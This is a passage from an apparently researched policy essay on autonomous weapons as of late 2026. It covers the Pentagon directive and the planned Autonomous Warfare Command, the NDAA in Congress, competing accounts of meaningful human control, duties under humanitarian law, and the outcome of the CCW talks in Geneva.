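A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in host countries, and whether the Pentagon had briefed its allies. He also asked whether the group that develops the Pentagon's autonomous weapons had staff who work on civilian harm. He worried that an enemy might trick American drones into causing an accident. If a drone based in an allied country hit a village there, that country might close its bases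 to American forces, which would help the enemy more than shooting down a hundred drones.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the text quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why, so members of Congress could know about a new edition before the public does. Until a new edition appears, the 2023 edition remains the best guide to the rules, but it may no longer be in force.

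Congress could settle some of these questions in the annual defence bill. Senate proposals to put requirements for autonomous weapons into law are attractive because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

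As of 17 November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with the dispute over defence spending. No final text seems to have appeared by early December. If Congress doesn't finish before January, the Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterms, will have to start again with a new bill.

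The Pentagon has begun to reorganise its forces around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, or top-level operational headquarters (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work and gives the Pentagon until 7 January to send the president its choice of commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

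Accounts differ on whether Congress must approve the new combatant command. Vincent writes that it needs authorisation in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that its planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. The Pentagon seems likely to go ahead either way, because according to the November memo the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

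In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the command's planners wrote that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" would determine which drone systems expand and which they drop. They also promised that nobody would declare a system ready "on paper". Judging drones by results is a good way to find out whether they hit what their crews aimed at. But combat can't be the first serious test of an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive, which requires testing however the Pentagon buys the weapon. Senior officials must also approve the weapon before operational use, even if it is called a prototype.

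The planners also want each regional commander to build a different mix of drones. A model approved for the Pacific may need another review before it flies in Europe, where the terrain, targets and enemy tactics differ. If the three senior officials can't keep up with the reviews, commanders will have a strong case for waivers.

### Whether a flexible standard is good enough

A ship's crew under attack by 20 missiles could run out of time if it had to approve every interception, whereas an officer planning an attack on a warehouse may have hours. The word "appropriate" is flexible enough for one rule to cover both cases. The American government also argued in 2018 that automatic identification and tracking can make weapons more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. If so, requiring a person to approve each attack might lead to more deaths.

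The example of defending a ship is a weak argument for leaving the standard vague for attack drones, because the directive has a separate exemption for ship defence. The argument from accuracy is stronger for drones that track a target a person has chosen than for drones that choose their own, because hit rates don't measure how well a drone chooses targets.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objects that the standard requires judgement instead of control. The objection has some force, because under the text a commander can judge a target carefully, launch a drone and then have no way to stop it if a school bus pulls up. The Pentagon also writes the rule, decides how much judgement is appropriate, reviews its own weapons and grants its own waivers.

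Supporters of the directive can reply that the review depends little on the word "appropriate". The reviewers also ask about limits on time and area, realistic tests, usable controls and the law of war, and a weapon can fail on any of these. The campaigners' preferred standard, meaningful human control, has no agreed definition either.

That is a fair answer to the charge that the directive is empty, but the lack of numbers is still a problem. The Pentagon could keep a flexible standard and still require every approval to state the largest area the weapon may search, the longest time it may fly without contact and the most drones one operator may supervise. Each approval could also state the share of planted errors that operators caught in exercises. The limits could differ for a ship's defences and a drone over a town, and the congressional committees that receive the yearly reports could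 check whether units had kept to them.

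## Meaningful human control and the treaty talks

"Meaningful human control" began as a campaign phrase. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty rule on legal reviews of new weapons, used it in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to the United Nations talks in Geneva. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recounts this history and notes that the phrase still has no accepted definition and no place in existing humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Even so, 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement to the talks in September 2025, according to The Cove. Its vagueness probably helped, because it lets states that disagree about particular weapons support the same phrase.

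### Three accounts of control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its best-known definition in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

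Liu and Xu explain that the two conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it results from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the mechanism to include machines. Suppose a commander sends a drone to stop military supplies on a road. The commander's reasons include sparing the wounded, so a drone that meets the tracking condition leaves an ambulance alone even if the commander never mentioned ambulances. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the drone or be able to stop it.

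On the operational account, a person has control only if they have enough information, enough time and a working means of intervening. These requirements roughly match the four conditions of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) want human control to make someone accountable and to ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives. They say this requires good training and design, but above all a rule about which decisions only people may make.

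Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. Long before a pilot releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, other people have set the campaign's aim, studied the target, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen the weapon. The pilot may never see the target. If control depended only on what the pilot knows at release, many ordinary air strikes would lack it. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, similarly concluded from recent military operations that concentrating on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons.

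### Four test cases

A fighter pilot fires a heat-seeking missile at an enemy bomber. Such missiles have been used in combat since 1958, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank. The pilot picks the target but can do nothing more after firing, so under the operational account there is control at launch but not during the flight. The missile poses no problem under the process account. Tracking is less certain because the missile responds to heat and would follow an airliner that crossed its path, though heat is a good enough substitute for the pilot's reasons when no other aircraft are nearby.

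The second case is a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives on it. The crew doesn't know which radar it will hit, or when. If the crew can't call it off, there is no human control after launch under the operational account. There may be plenty under the process account, provided planners knew which radars were in the area and limited the search. The munition responds to one of the commander's reasons, destroying air defences, but not to another, sparing a school next to the radar.

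The faster drone in the earlier veto example hit its target 1.5 seconds before the operator's order could take effect, so its veto button adds no human control on any of the three accounts. The drone is in the same position as the homing missile if a person chose the target, or the circling munition if software did. Longo warns that oversight rules can end up demonstrating control only "on paper", as a button like this would.

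In the last case, an AI operator finds targets and a person approves every attack within a few seconds. The person is in the loop but lacks the information and time to judge, so there is no control under the operational account. There could still be some under tracking, if the AI responded to the commander's reasons better than the hurried approver does. Tracing requires only one person to understand the AI, so a commander or a tester could meet that condition even if the approver does not. Under the process account, the answer depends on who did the earlier work. If the same AI also sorted the intelligence and drew up the target list, people may not have exercised independent judgement at any stage.

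| Case | Tracking and tracing | Operational account | Whole-process account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Yes, if heat reliably marks the target | Only at launch | Yes |
| Munition that circles until it detects a radar | Doubtful near civilians | Only at launch | Yes, if planners checked the area and set limits |
| Drone with a veto no one can use in time | Depends on the software, not the veto | Not once the software takes over | Depends on who chose the target and how |
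| AI operator with approvals in seconds | Possibly | No | Only if people did the earlier work |

The accounts disagree most about the circling munition and the AI operator. Someone who cares about planning may accept the munition and reject the AI operator, even though a person approves each attack only with the AI operator.

Each account also has a weakness that a force could exploit. Under the process account, it could cite an earlier meeting as proof of control. Under the operational account, it has control if its operator is attentive, even if the plan is terrible. Tracking requires a test of whether an AI responds to the right reasons, and no such test exists for choosing targets in war. Longo adds that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, whom he calls a "moral crumple zone". Someone given two seconds to approve an attack would be likely to take that blame.

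### What humanitarian law requires of the people who attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control", but it does impose duties on people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the three main ones:

- **Distinction:** the attacker must tell civilians from combatants, and may aim only at fighters and military objectives.
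- **Proportionality:** the attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- **Precautions:** the attacker must take feasible steps to protect civilians.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to the same three principles.

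These duties stay the same when software replaces a pilot, because they fall on the people who order the attack. If K-2 put an AI at its control station, the officer who sent the drone to a road would still have to consider who else used that road. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) defends autonomous weapons by arguing that nobody has to program the machine itself to judge whether a target is a military objective, since people can ensure in other ways that the attack is lawful.

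That argument works well for a terminal guidance drone, whose crew verifies the target before handing the dive over to the software. It is harder to apply when software chooses the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks what the duty to verify requires in that case. Nobody can verify a truck that the software hasn't found yet, but the commander can verify that only military trucks use the area, that the software recognises them reliably there, and that the search will end before the information goes out of date. This may amount to verification over an isolated trench line, but almost certainly not in a town with a bus route.

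Proportionality is also difficult to assess because the value of destroying a target changes with the battle. Software might count the people near a truck, but the value of destroying that truck may be high while the enemy is attacking and almost nothing an hour later. A commander who won't see the final target must decide before launch how much civilian harm any permitted target could justify, then choose an area where the attack is unlikely to cause more.

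The duty to cancel doesn't make every weapon without a recall function unlawful, since artillery shells can't be recalled either. But a shell lands within a minute or so, while a drone may search for much longer. If a planner could use a drone with a working veto without much harm to the mission, they should have a good reason for choosing one that lacks it.

A person approving an AI's recommendations has the same duty to verify. The Cove suggests that a legal officer first ask whether the target can be identified as lawful using evidence that doesn't come from the AI. An approver who can't answer that is relying on the AI alone. The Cove also raises the question of whether lawyers must review an AI targeting system again when its developers update or replace the model. Article 36 of the protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, but replacing the model can change which targets an existing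 weapon attacks.

### British, NATO, Russian and Chinese policy

British policy comes closest to the campaigners' language. The Cove quotes a 2024 defence publication that requires "appropriate human oversight", and wider policy that refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The word "appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American standard of appropriate levels of human judgment. Britain uses the campaigners' phrase in its own policy, but the government has declined to back a binding treaty, according to a November report in the newspaper The National cited by Common Dreams.

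NATO's principles for AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They apply to military AI in general, so they don't specify when a person must be able to stop a drone. An ally could meet them by having a person approve each attack or by setting limits before launch.

Russia also accepts human control in principle. Its delegate called such control important for complying with humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. But he said states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, and he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under that policy, Russia could call almost any arrangement human control. Even if Ukraine's investigators are right that Russia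 lets AI choose the final target, Russia could say a person exercised control by launching the drone.

China has supported a limited ban, which would prohibit using the weapons but leave states free to develop and build them. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law, with the note "on use only". China's 2018 position paper for the talks also defined the weapons very narrowly. Weapons would count only if they were lethal, acted without human control throughout a task, could not be terminated once started, killed indiscriminately and evolved through learning. This definition would exclude a drone with a working off switch. At the September meeting, China said it supported further development of rules and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

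### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus at the start of September. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired it, told a United Nations meeting that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. They also specify how people should exercise both, and require that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

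The definition matters most for AI operators. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June draft as covering both weapons and any "functionally integrated technological components" that together can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. An AI at a control station would seem to be such a component. It is therefore much harder under the Geneva wording than under the American directive to argue that the aircraft alone is the weapon system.

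According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the group adopted the text that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not its purpose or primary function. The American directive gives more weight to how people intend to use a weapon. A drone with its target-choosing mode switched off might therefore avoid senior review in Washington but still fall within the Geneva definition.

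The definition excludes a system that attacks a specific group of targets that people have chosen. CNAS describes an American missile that was meant to release small munitions over a group of vehicles selected by people, with each munition then picking its own vehicle. On the chair's reading, the definition would not cover such a weapon. It would cover a drone sent to find any military truck, which the American directive also counts as autonomous.

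Several states insisted on changes that weakened the text in the final days. Russia and the United States were among them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, not international law as a whole. Austria told the September meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations", but wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations.

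The wording on control had also changed. Delegates had earlier discussed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the chair asked whether people could exercise it before the system selected a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The operational and process accounts differ on this question. The experts later settled on "control and human judgment", which no longer puts "human" before "control". Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Without that clarification, a government could have argued that an AI operator supplied the control.

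Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said on record that the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Other states don't have to accept this looser reading, but it shows how much disagreement the consensus leaves unresolved.

### What the elements would require of a strike drone

Lipa's Bumblebee would fall outside the definition if its software could attack only a target that a person had marked. The law of war would still require Lipa and his navigator to verify the building and consider who might be inside.

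If the same drone could search four square kilometres for military trucks, it would fall within the definition. Its commander would have to exercise judgement before launch and understand what the software was likely to do there, including how often it mistook civilian lorries for military ones and whether snow made those mistakes more common. The July draft had also required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). With that requirement gone, a force could argue that it had met the elements by knowing its software's error rate, even if that rate was high, though using a very inaccurate weapon near civilians could still break the law of war.

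An AI operator that needs a person's approval for every attack is harder to classify. If the unit can switch off the approval step in software, the system can attack alone and probably falls within the definition. Otherwise, it looks more like decision support, which SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, treats separately from autonomous weapons. SIPRI recommends that states consider whether decision support needs separate talks. An AI whose recommendations people approve in two seconds could therefore fall outside the new rules altogether, which would be a serious gap.

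The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two further limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. This ban would cover the reported Terminator-mode test near Bakhmut, in which quadcopters attacked soldiers without a data link. The other would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. That would exclude objects that are targets only because of how they are being used, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. The warehouse at Borysivka became a target only because a drone crew was using it, so under this rule people could still choose to attack it, but they couldn't send autonomous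 weapons to look for others like it.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In December 2023, the United States had voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4, according to Common Dreams. The 2023 resolution confirmed that such weapons must respect the laws of war, so the two votes aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with growing US resistance to new rules.

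A large majority in New York can't force a decision in Geneva, because any one of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement. By September, 70 of them supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting talks on a set of rules, as Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

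They didn't get that mandate. Early on 21 November the parties agreed to give experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported, but the parties haven't committed to one. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS also reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

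The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delay endangered civilians. The campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

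Nakamitsu has a point, because the earlier mandate was only for elements, while this one is for an instrument. But the states that objected to the word "negotiate" can also object to a binding protocol in 2028. Human Rights Watch has long suggested negotiating outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Supporters could then agree on stricter rules without the consent of Russia or the United States. Neither country would have to join, however, so the treaty might not bind some of the armies most likely to use these drones.
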